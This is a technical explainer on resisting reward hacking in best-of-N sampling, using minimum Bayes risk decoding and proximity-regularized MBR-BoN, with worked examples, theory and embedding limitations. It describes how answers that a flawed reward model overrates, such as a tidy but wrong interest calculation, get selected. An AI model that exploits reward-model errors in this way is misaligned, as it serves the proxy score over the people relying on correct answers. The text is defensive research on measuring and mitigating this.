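# Choosing typical answers to resist reward hacking: minimum Bayes risk decoding and proximity-regularized best-of-N

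## Why picking the highest-scoring answer can go wrong

Language models produce text by random sampling, so one prompt can yield a different answer each time. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to the same prompt, scores each with a second model, and returns the answer with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding starts from the same N answers but returns the one most similar to the others, without using a scoring model. Researchers have tried to combine the two methods because the scoring model in best-of-N makes mistakes, and the more answers it scores, the more likely it is that a mistake determines which answer is returned.

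### Best-of-N, step by step

The language model that supplies the answers is the reference policy, written π_ref. The scoring model is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write out the procedure for a prompt x. Draw N answers independently from π_ref; these form the pool. Compute the reward R(x, y) of every answer y in the pool. Return the answer with the largest reward:

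$$y_{\text{BoN}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} R(x, y)$$

Much of the procedure's appeal is that it leaves the language model unchanged. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* that it works even when users can access only the model's outputs. When preferences change, only the reward model needs updating.

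R is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true quality of an answer, which nobody can measure on demand for every prompt. To find out how far the two diverge, experimenters need another measure that the selection rule never uses, called the gold reward. On mathematics problems, it can be a check of the final answer. For open-ended prompts, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed gold reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxies on its preferences, and tracked the gap between proxy and gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ran a larger version, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. The gold model also makes errors, so these experiments strictly measure how far a small model departs from a large one.

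### Why a larger N helps, and then can hurt

If the reference policy answers correctly with probability p, a pool of N samples contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 5%, that probability is 5% with one sample and 96% with 64. With a perfect reward model, the accuracy of the selected answer would equal this probability.

When the reward model is imperfect, an answer's proxy reward is its true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring answer usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the value of the prize.

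But overrating alone does not make quality fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which true quality and the reward model's error both follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves). In that model, the true quality of the selected answer keeps rising with N, but more slowly than it would with a perfect reward model. Quality falls only when errors dominate among the very highest scores.

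Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when that happens. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the proxy rewards of correct answers follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The largest of N Gaussian draws lies near μ + σ√(2 log N). At small N the means settle the contest, and correct answers usually have the higher mean. As N grows, the term with σ takes over, and the group with the wider spread wins. If that group is the wrong answers, the two maxima draw level at roughly

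$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The crossover point is very sensitive to the spreads. With a difference in means of 1 and σ_c = 1, raising σ_w from 1.2 to 1.3 moves the crossover from about 270,000 samples, far more than anyone would draw for one prompt, to about 260. If correct answers have the wider spread, there is no crossover and accuracy climbs toward 100%.

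Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had a higher average proxy reward, but wrong answers often had a larger variance. This combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as more answers are sampled.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming any particular curve. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model over ordinary samples from the reference policy. Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any given answer by at most N, so the average squared error on the answer it returns can be as large as Nε². With rewards between 0 and 1, and up to constants and a logarithm, their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy is

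$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

where C is small if the reference policy often produces the kind of answer the comparison policy gives. The first term shrinks with N because a bigger pool is more likely to hold a good answer. The second grows because a bigger pool reaches further into the rare answers on which the reward model may be badly wrong. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √N, so the second term is more than an artifact of the proof.

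An exploit is an answer whose proxy reward is far above what its true quality warrants. Suppose one sample in a thousand is an exploit that outscores every ordinary answer. With N = 1, best-of-N returns an exploit 0.1% of the time. With N = 512, the pool contains at least one exploit 40% of the time, and best-of-N returns one whenever it does. This reward hacking becomes more frequent as N grows, even though the generating model and the reward model stay the same.

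### How large the fall is in practice

Yu and colleagues measured the effect with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open reward model called OASST, and N from 1 to 512. The gold reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the harder problems of MATH-500, accuracy fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

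In one of their examples of these exploits, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month and pays after three months. An answer with a very high proxy reward is tidy and explains each step, but makes two mistakes. It treats the rate as annual, converting three months into a quarter of a year, and then calculates 100 × 0.02 × 0.25 as 5 instead of 0.5. It concludes that Mandy owes $105. A correct answer, $106, received a low score.

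Like many of the high-scoring answers, that example also omits the marker that the prompt requires before the final number. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, whether or not they follow the format. So part of the drop on GSM8K probably comes from correct numbers in the wrong format. These answers still fail to follow the prompt, but the failure is milder than the figures suggest.

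Whether best-of-N goes wrong depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues ran it on GSM8K with the model Phi-3-Mini and N = 8,192. With OASST as the reward model, accuracy was 5.6% below that of a single sample. With three larger reward models, it was 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% above. With a good enough reward model for the task, the decline may never appear. But it can also start early. Jinnai and colleagues cite earlier work in which best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels were noise, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In their own tests with little training data for the proxy reward model, the decline began beyond N = 32.

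More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold reward grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Over this five-hundredfold increase in data, the square root of the logarithm rises from about 2.5 to 3.6.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the problem also occurs outside text, in models that control robots, where best-of-N increasingly selects candidates whose predicted scores are too high as N grows.

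One remedy is to stop at a moderate N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-tuned N is optimal when the goal is to win head-to-head comparisons. But N is hard to tune because the turning point depends on the reward model and the prompt, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to locate in practice. A pool small enough to keep exploits out will also miss good answers. These problems are a reason to keep N large and change how the winner is chosen.

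### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

MBR decoding is much older than reward models for chatbots. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, trace it to statistical decision theory and a 1977 textbook by Bickel and Doksum. The principle there is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss when the truth is uncertain. In text generation the action is the output y, and the loss L(y, y') is the cost of giving y when y' was the right output. If the model's probabilities stand in for the uncertainty about what is right, the Bayes risk of y is

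$$\text{Risk}(y) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, L(y, y')$$

Minimum Bayes risk decoding may not choose the most probable output. A sentence has many acceptable translations, each with a tiny probability, and the single most probable string may resemble none of them. A translation close to many plausible ones is a safer choice. Speech recognition researchers were using the method by 2000, and Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004).

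The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it exactly. Most recent work follows Eikema and Aziz, who in 2020 estimated it from independent random samples of the model's output. Their reason, as Bertsch and colleagues summarize it, was that such samples reflect the data far better than the results of beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability text. Replacing the loss with a utility function U(y, y'), which measures how well y would serve if y' were right, gives the modern form:

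$$y_{\text{MBR}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in \text{pool}} U(y, y')$$

The average on the right is the proximity score of y. U usually measures how similar two answers are. Early systems compared words, while Jinnai and colleagues convert each answer into a vector with an embedding model and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If U is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they differ, the rule becomes majority voting.

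In a hypothetical pool of five answers, four are variations on the same explanation, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. Each of the four has a proximity score of (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.72, and the fifth has a score of (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36. MBR decoding returns one of the four, regardless of the fifth answer's proxy reward.

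Jinnai and colleagues describe the winner as the medoid of the pool, its most central member. Unlike a mean, a medoid must be one of the points. Averaging five essays gives nothing readable, but one of the five always has the greatest average similarity to the rest.

### The outlier hypothesis

If the fifth answer is again among the best-of-N candidates and is an exploit with the highest proxy reward, best-of-N returns it, but MBR decoding does not. This is the idea behind using MBR against reward hacking, either alone or by adding the proximity score to the proxy reward, as Jinnai and colleagues proposed. If exploits are rare and unlike ordinary answers, preferring typical answers should exclude them without anyone having to know what they look like. This argument depends on three assumptions.

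There is some reason to expect exploits to be rare in the pool. If the reward model's average squared error over ordinary samples is small, only a small share of those samples can have large errors. But this reasoning fails on prompts where the reward model is generally inaccurate, and it doesn't rule out a flaw that many samples trigger. If a third of the pool shares one exploit, those answers raise each other's proximity scores.

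**Exploits must look different to the utility function.** Mandy's $105 and $106 show how this can fail, because two worked solutions that differ in a step and a digit can look nearly identical to a measure of overall similarity. In translation, Bertsch and colleagues cite a finding that MBR decoding with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, produced more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them.

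Choosing the most typical answer assumes that good answers are typical. Bertsch and colleagues describe outputs unlike the rest as risky because they may be much worse or much better than the consensus, so a rule that avoids outliers also rejects the unusually good ones. On hard problems, the consensus itself may be wrong. The best accuracy that Yu and colleagues obtained on MATH-500 with the reward model was 11.5%. Their tests included N = 1, so a single sample was correct at most about one time in nine. The correct answer can still be the most central one if the wrong answers vary widely, but if they cluster around a common mistake, MBR decoding will return that mistake.

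## How reward and similarity are combined

By ignoring the reward model, MBR decoding avoids its errors but also loses whatever it gets right. MBR-BoN, the combined rule that Jinnai and colleagues proposed, keeps both signals:

$$y_{\text{MBR-BoN}}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \text{pool}} \left[ R(x, y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in \text{pool}} U(y, y') \right]$$

The regularization strength β ≥ 0 sets how much proxy reward one unit of similarity is worth. The rule reduces to best-of-N at β = 0, where the second term vanishes, and approaches MBR decoding as β grows without limit and the reward stops mattering. Some papers call the rule RBoN_WD because the proximity score is, apart from its sign, a Wasserstein distance, which here is the minimum average distance needed to move all of the pool's probability onto that one answer.

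### The algorithm

For a single prompt, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N answers and compute their proxy rewards, as in best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 answers, each at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.
2. Run an embedding model on each answer to get N vectors. Theirs was all-mpnet-base-v2, a small open model whose vectors have 768 numbers.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.
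4. Average each answer's N similarities, including the one to itself, to get its proximity score, s.
5. Add β times s to each proxy reward and return the answer with the highest sum.

Steps 2 to 4 don't use the prompt, so the proximity score measures only how closely an answer resembles the reference policy's usual answers to the question, not whether the answer addresses it.

A little algebra shows what the average measures. Scale every vector to length 1, write u for one answer's vector, and let m be the mean of all N. The average cosine is then the dot product u·m, and the squared distance from the answer to the pool's center is

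$$\|u - m\|^2 = 1 - 2s + \|m\|^2$$

Since m is the same for every answer, ranking answers by proximity score is the same as ranking them by closeness to the center.

Jinnai and colleagues checked this link on 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each, after compressing the embeddings to a few principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most). The correlation between an answer's proximity score and its distance from the center was −0.57 with two components and −0.85 with ten. Because the algebra guarantees the link in the full space, these figures mostly measure how much of the embedding survives the compression, and they aren't evidence that central answers are good. More informatively, an answer's log-probability under the language model had almost no correlation with its distance from the center (about 0.1 at most), so an answer can be typical in this sense without being probable.

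### When an ordinary answer beats an exploit

Let e be an exploit and t an ordinary answer with a lower proxy reward. The rule prefers t when

$$R_t + \beta s_t > R_e + \beta s_e$$

which rearranges to

$$\beta\,(s_t - s_e) > R_e - R_t$$

The right side is the exploit's lead in proxy reward, and the left side is what it loses by being less typical. If t has the higher proximity score, dividing by the difference gives a threshold for β:

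$$\beta > \frac{R_e - R_t}{s_t - s_e}$$

If β exceeds the threshold for any one ordinary answer, the exploit will not be returned. In a pool with several ordinary answers, β therefore only needs to exceed the smallest of these ratios. But if the exploit is at least as central as every ordinary answer, no value of β will remove it, and a larger β can only increase its lead.

The difference in proximity scores has a simple form. Each answer's similarity to itself is 1, and the similarity between t and e appears in both scores, so these terms cancel:

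$$s_t - s_e = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \neq t,\, e} \big[ U(t, y') - U(e, y') \big]$$

Only the other N − 2 answers count. How closely the exploit resembles the particular answer competing with it makes no difference.

The regularizer can also offset only a limited difference in proxy reward. If no cosine in the pool is negative, any two proximity scores differ by less than 1, so an exploit whose proxy reward exceeds that of every ordinary answer by β or more is always selected. Many reward models put no upper limit on their scores, so for any fixed β, a sufficiently overrated answer is still selected.

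The threshold also depends on the reward model's scale. Adding a constant to all the proxy rewards has no effect, but multiplying them by ten multiplies the threshold by ten. A value of β that works with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong for another, which is why Jinnai and colleagues tuned it separately for each.

### A pool of five answers

In a hypothetical pool of five answers, A, B and C are versions of the same sound answer, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another. D takes a different approach and has a similarity of 0.5 to each of those three. E is an exploit with a similarity of 0.2 to all the others. D is truly the best answer, and E is worthless.

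A, B and C each have a proximity score of (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.70. For D it is (1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.54, and for E it is (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36.

| Answer | Proxy reward (total at β = 0) | Proximity score | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.70 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.70 | 2.60 | **3.30** |
| C | 0.8 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 2.90 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 3.12 |
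| E | **2.0** | 0.36 | **2.72** | 3.08 |

Best-of-N returns E, a worthless answer. MBR-BoN returns B, a decent one, once β exceeds (2.0 − 1.2) / (0.70 − 0.36) ≈ 2.35. The proxy reward is still useful here because A, B and C tie at 0.70 under MBR decoding alone, and MBR-BoN breaks the tie by picking the one with the highest reward.

D never has the highest score, whatever the value of β. It scores higher than E only when β exceeds 0.5 / 0.18 ≈ 2.78, but B already scores higher than D once β exceeds 0.3 / 0.16 ≈ 1.88. E has the highest score until β reaches about 2.35, and B has the highest score above that.

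The reason is clearer on a graph with each answer's proximity score on the horizontal axis and its proxy reward on the vertical axis. At D's proximity score of 0.54, a straight line from E to B has a height of about 1.58. D's proxy reward is 1.5, so it lies just below the line, and a weighted sum of the two scores never selects a point below a line segment joining two other answers. If D's proxy reward were 1.6, it would be selected, but only for β between about 2.2 and 2.5. A good but unusual answer can therefore be passed over even when the reward model ranks it above every typical answer.

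### Which differences an embedding captures

The similarities in that example are made up. In practice the embedding model computes them, and whether an exploit gets a similarity of 0.2 or 0.9 depends on what that model learned to tell apart.

According to its Hugging Face page, *all-mpnet-base-v2* was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts, such as Reddit comments, duplicate questions, and questions with their answers. For each text, the model had to identify its true partner among randomly chosen alternatives. Those alternatives are usually about something else, so the model can rely mostly on topic and vocabulary, and knowing whether a statement is true rarely helps.

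Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, measured the consequences with several embedding models, including this one. For each of 212 questions, the dataset pairs a correct answer with two false ones, one that a non-expert wrote from memory and one that a language model wrote on request. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the average similarity between the correct and the false answer was 0.77 when the human wrote the false answer and 0.89 when the language model did. It was 0.10 on HaluEval, an older benchmark whose false answers differ much more from the correct ones.

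The threshold formula requires a much larger β when the exploit resembles the ordinary answers. Suppose the ordinary answers in a large pool have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and an exploit leads the best of them by 0.8 in proxy reward, as E leads B. If the exploit's similarity to the ordinary answers is 0.10, the proximity scores differ by about 0.85 and a β just under 1 is enough. If its similarity is 0.89, the scores differ by only 0.06 and β must exceed 13. With β that large, a difference of 0.1 in proximity outweighs 1.3 points of reward, more than the whole range of rewards in the five-answer pool, so the rule is effectively MBR decoding.

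The content of a false answer also affects how far its embedding is from that of a correct answer. In one of Marín's examples, a false answer describes GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows sharing a value, as splitting a query across machines. It keeps the structure and technical vocabulary of a correct answer, so the embedding hardly moves. Another false answer explains the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way to correct protein folding, and its words from a neighboring field shift the embedding noticeably. An exploit that changes the subject or vocabulary should therefore stand out, but one that puts wrong content into a familiar template may not.

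Embedding models are particularly weak at handling negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested the embedding model that Jinnai and colleagues used. It gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. On NevIR, a search benchmark in which the right document depends on a negation, the model scored 8.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail on a similar example.

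Embedding models also struggle to tell numbers apart. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 of them 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, if the question is who owns more than 15% of a company, one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They are therefore unlikely to separate Mandy's $105 from $106 by the final digit alone.

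A longer text can be similar to a reference because they share a topic, even if its details are invented. For example, an invented biography of a computer scientist still resembles the real one if it names the right subfield. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared about 128,000 model-written descriptions of people with reference descriptions. The average similarity was 0.88 when the model had recognized the person and 0.80 when it had not, and the two groups overlapped so heavily that no cutoff could separate them.

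A newer embedding model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tried to detect HaluEval's false answers by their similarity to a source document. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a cutoff that caught about 95% of the false answers also flagged every faithful one. When the language model GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, it caught 67% of the false ones and flagged 7% of the faithful ones. An embedding cutoff set to catch the same 67% still flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. Sinha compared answers with a document, however, while MBR-BoN compares them with one another. In Marín's measurements, HaluEval's false answers lay far from the correct ones, so comparison with a pool of correct answers might have caught errors that comparison with the document missed.

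Training aimed at a specific weakness helps. Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions. The similarity between the "real" and "hoax" sentences fell to 0.39 and the score on NevIR rose to 40.6%, but performance on general benchmarks dropped slightly. Since U can be any measure of similarity, such a model could replace the original without changing the rule.

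Some evidence indicates that similarities within a pool are more informative than these failures suggest. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) uses embeddings of several sampled answers to detect when a model is making things up, since answers tend to be more spread out when the model is uncertain. It performs about as well as methods that use a separate model to check whether the answers imply one another.

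But that method detects whether a question is hard for the model, which is easier than finding the one bad answer in a pool. It also works best with a similarity function that gives weight only to answers nearly identical in meaning. In the usual form of this function, with the reported setting, a cosine of 0.99 becomes 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 becomes practically zero. Using this function as U would push MBR decoding toward majority voting. That may suit short factual answers, but in a pool of essays hardly any two would count as similar.

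According to Hugging Face, the embedding model also ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces, roughly 300 words, and its makers intended it for sentences and short paragraphs. The 256-token limit in Jinnai and colleagues' experiments kept their answers within that range. If two longer answers shared their first 384 word pieces, they would get the same vector even if their endings differed, while the reward model might score them very differently.

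### Computing cost

The number of pairs of answers to compare grows with N², from 8,128 for N = 128 to 523,776 for N = 1,024. Jinnai and colleagues call this one of the method's critical limitations, but it added little time at the N = 128 they used. On an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-center chip, generating the answers took 134 seconds, computing the rewards took 0.1 seconds, and computing the proximity scores took 2 seconds. MBR-BoN therefore took about 1.5% longer than best-of-N. Their generation code wasn't optimized for speed, so the proximity scores would take up a larger share of the time in a system that generates answers faster.

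Even if all 2 seconds grew with N², computing the proximity scores would take about 2 minutes at N = 1,024, while generation would take 18 minutes. The two times would be equal only near N = 8,600.

With cosine similarity, a program can compute the proximity scores without comparing pairs of answers. Each answer's score equals u·m, where u is the answer's vector and m is the average of all N vectors, so the program computes m once and then takes one dot product per answer. The scores are exactly the same as those from comparing every pair, and the work grows in proportion to N.

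Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, apply the same idea to translation, where the utility function often takes more computation. They average the representations of all the sampled translations and score each candidate once against that average. For chrF, a measure based on shared character sequences, the method is exact apart from a slight change in the measure's definition. For COMET, the learned measure of translation quality, it is an approximation, because COMET passes the embeddings through another neural network, so scoring against the average embedding does not give the average of the individual scores.

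With COMET and 1,024 samples, comparing all pairs took 23.1 of the 27.9 seconds needed per sentence. Averaging cut the 23.1 seconds to 1.1. Quality on a separate automatic measure fell from 74.93 to 74.67, still above the 73.17 of beam search. Using the average only to pick the 20 best candidates, then comparing those with all the samples, took 1.5 seconds and recovered most of the loss, scoring 74.87.

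Averaging doesn't work for utility functions that process two texts jointly, because they produce no separate vector for each text. For these, Vamvas and Sennrich point to other shortcuts, such as comparing each candidate with only a subset of the samples, or discarding weak candidates early and using the remaining comparisons for the others.

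## What the theory proves and assumes

Adding a similarity score to a reward started as a heuristic. Jinnai and colleagues showed that the proximity score measures closeness to the reference policy's answers, but this doesn't explain why closeness should protect against a flawed reward model. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, offer an explanation by showing that, for a randomized method related to MBR-BoN, the regularized objective equals the worst result that a certain set of reward errors could produce. How well this protects depends on how closely that set matches the errors reward models actually make.

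### The proximity score as a transport cost

A transport plan turns one probability distribution over the answers in the pool, P, into another, Q, by specifying how much probability moves from each answer to each other answer. Moving one unit of probability from y to y' has cost C(y, y'). The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the lowest total cost of any such plan.

Now let P be the rule "always output y", which puts all its probability on y, and let Q be the pool's empirical distribution, which puts 1/N on each answer. All the probability starts at y, and 1/N of it must end up at each y'. Only one plan does this, so there is nothing to minimize over:

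$$W(\text{always } y,\ \text{pool}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in \text{pool}} C(y, y')$$

With C = 1 − U, the right side is 1 minus the proximity score, so the answer with the highest proximity score has the smallest Wasserstein distance to the pool. Jinnai and colleagues set C = −U in their proof, which lowers every distance by 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The proof holds for any utility function, including a useless one. It shows what the average measures, but not whether a small distance makes an answer better.

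Jinnai and colleagues chose this distance partly because KL divergence, the usual penalty when developers train models on preferences, ignores meaning. It treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different outputs. KL divergence is also hard to estimate from a small sample. For one prompt, about actors who started on Broadway, Jinnai and colleagues' values for 128 answers ranged from 627 to 5,870.

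### The worst case over reward errors

The randomized relative of MBR-BoN doesn't commit to one answer. It chooses a distribution π over the pool, then draws the answer from π. The best π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x, y)] - \beta\, W(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where in practice the pool stands in for π_ref. To state the theorem, write the true reward as R* = R − βΔ, so that βΔ(y) is the amount by which the reward model overrates y. Suppose that for every two answers

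$$|\Delta(y) - \Delta(y')| \le C(y, y')$$

In other words, the reward model's error can change between two answers by at most β times the distance between them. Ichihara and colleagues show that the best π also solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\Delta} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \beta\Delta] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta] \Big\}$$

An imaginary adversary picks the most damaging error that the condition allows, and π is the distribution that does best against it.

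The last term is there because the condition limits only differences between errors. Without it, the adversary could overrate every answer by a million points and drive the minimum down without limit. Substituting R* gives a simpler reading of the whole expression:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R^*] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]$$

The final term doesn't depend on π, so the randomized rule maximizes the gain in true reward over a random sample from the reference policy, assuming the worst error the condition permits.

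The proof relies on a second way of computing a Wasserstein distance. The distance equals the largest gap between the two distributions in the average of any function whose values at two answers differ by no more than C. Computing the regularizer is therefore already a search for the most damaging error.

This second method requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going through a third answer is never shorter than going directly. Cosine distance, which Ichihara and colleagues use, doesn't satisfy it. For vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two 45-degree steps add up to only 0.59. The penalty can then be larger than the damage any permitted error could do. The objective is still a safe lower limit on the guaranteed gain, but the distribution that maximizes it may not have the best worst case. Using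 the angle itself as the distance would fix this, because it satisfies the triangle inequality.

### What the randomized rule does

The randomized rule turns out to be simple. Each answer in the pool carries 1/N of the probability, and the rule can decide separately where to move each share. So it is equivalent to drawing an answer y' at random from the pool and then returning the y with the highest value of

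$$R(x, y) - \beta\, C(y, y')$$

It replaces the drawn answer only if another one offers a gain in proxy reward greater than β times the distance.

With β = 3, the rule replaces only C in the five-answer pool from the previous section. Moving from C to B raises the proxy reward by 0.4, which exceeds the penalty of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The rule therefore returns B 40% of the time and A, D and the exploit E 20% each. MBR-BoN with the same β always returns B.

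No value of β makes the randomized rule avoid E entirely, because E has the highest proxy reward and the rule always keeps it when it is drawn. Raising β can only lower E's probability toward its share of the pool, since the rule approaches plain random sampling as β grows without limit. MBR-BoN instead approaches MBR decoding. "Robust" here means protected against doing worse than a random sample, which is weaker than avoiding exploits.

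Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't directly apply to MBR-BoN, the deterministic rule. A limited version still applies. The penalty matches the worst-case error for every distribution π, including those that put all their probability on one answer. So if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, MBR-BoN returns the single answer with the best worst case.

But that worst case can be bad. The average proxy reward in the five-answer pool is 1.3. At β = 3, the guaranteed gain from always returning B is

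$$1.2 - 1.3 - 3 \times (1 - 0.70) = -1.0$$

so B could be a full point worse than a random draw. The other four answers have even lower guarantees. The randomized rule guarantees a gain of 0.02, and its guarantee can never be negative because it can always fall back on random sampling. In the experiments, though, it did no better overall than the deterministic rule.

### Which errors the condition excludes

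The condition allows large errors on unusual answers, but similar answers must have similar errors. With β = 2, the errors on two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.10 can differ by up to 1.8 points. Marín measured an average similarity of 0.89 between correct answers and false ones written by a language model, and at that similarity the errors can differ by only 0.22. If two answers have identical embeddings, their errors must be identical too. This would include two long answers that differ only past the embedding model's input limit.

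The condition can fail even if the reward model scores similar texts similarly. Suppose true quality is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reward model gives Mandy's $105 and $106 the same score. Its errors on the two answers then differ by 1, because their true quality differs by 1. If the two solutions have a similarity of 0.97, the condition holds only when β is at least 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33. So the theory is least suited to tasks where one small step decides whether an answer is right. How often exploits of this kind occur is an empirical question.

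A larger β widens the set of permitted errors, and a large enough β includes any given error unless the two answers have the same embedding. But raising β loses useful information from the reward model, and a very large β makes MBR-BoN ignore the reward. Ichihara and colleagues also note that when the proxy reward closely tracks the gold reward, guarding against errors that aren't there leads to overly cautious choices.

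They also state that they did not analyze whether actual reward errors meet the condition. The condition could be tested directly wherever gold rewards are available on the same scale as the proxy. For each pair of answers in a pool, the test computes the difference in error divided by the distance between the answers. The largest ratio is the smallest β for which the condition holds. In the five-answer pool, if E's true reward is 0 and the other scores are accurate, that ratio is 2.0 / 0.8 = 2.5.

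A version of the theorem for KL divergence, which Ichihara and colleagues adapt from earlier work, permits a different set of errors:

$$\sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

where Δ(y) is now the full amount by which the reward model overrates y. Since no single term in the sum can exceed 1, an answer with probability p can be overrated by at most β log(1/p). That is 6.9β for an answer that appears once in a thousand samples, but only 1.1β for one that makes up a third of them.

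The KL condition thus allows two near-identical texts to have very different errors if both texts are rare, but it rules out large errors on common answers. The Wasserstein condition doesn't depend on how common an answer is. The randomized KL rule performed poorly in tests by Ichihara and colleagues, who suggested that the real errors may have been larger than the theory allows.

### A guarantee for MBR decoding alone

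MBR decoding has its own guarantee, which doesn't involve a reward model. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human answers to a prompt follow a distribution, P_human, and defines the best answer as the one with the highest average utility against those answers. MBR decoding has no access to these human answers, so it uses N samples from the model's distribution, P_model, instead.

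With probability at least 1 − δ, the average utility of the answer it returns falls short of the best by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{36}{N}\sqrt{d \log d} + 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The theorem requires a utility function that is a dot product of two embeddings. Cosine similarity qualifies once the vectors have length 1, but COMET, the learned measure of translation quality, doesn't.

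The part of the bound due to random sampling eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the rate Ichihara and colleagues emphasize, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The Wasserstein term doesn't shrink as N grows. If the model's answers differ systematically from human ones, more samples only give a more precise estimate of what is typical for the model.

The bound is uninformative at the sizes used in Jinnai and colleagues' experiments, which had 128 samples and 768 dimensions. With δ = 5%, the 1/√N term is 0.46 and the term containing d is about 20, but utility can't exceed 1. Even if the model matches the human distribution perfectly, the bound drops below 1 only at about 2,900 samples. The actual shortfall may be much smaller, since Ichihara and colleagues have not proved the bound tight. Their simulations used four dimensions, and they did not test the bound on real language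 tasks.

One step of the proof also needs the returned answer to have a proximity score at least as high as the best answer would have. This is certain only if the best answer is among the candidates, which it usually won't be with 128 samples from an enormous space of texts.

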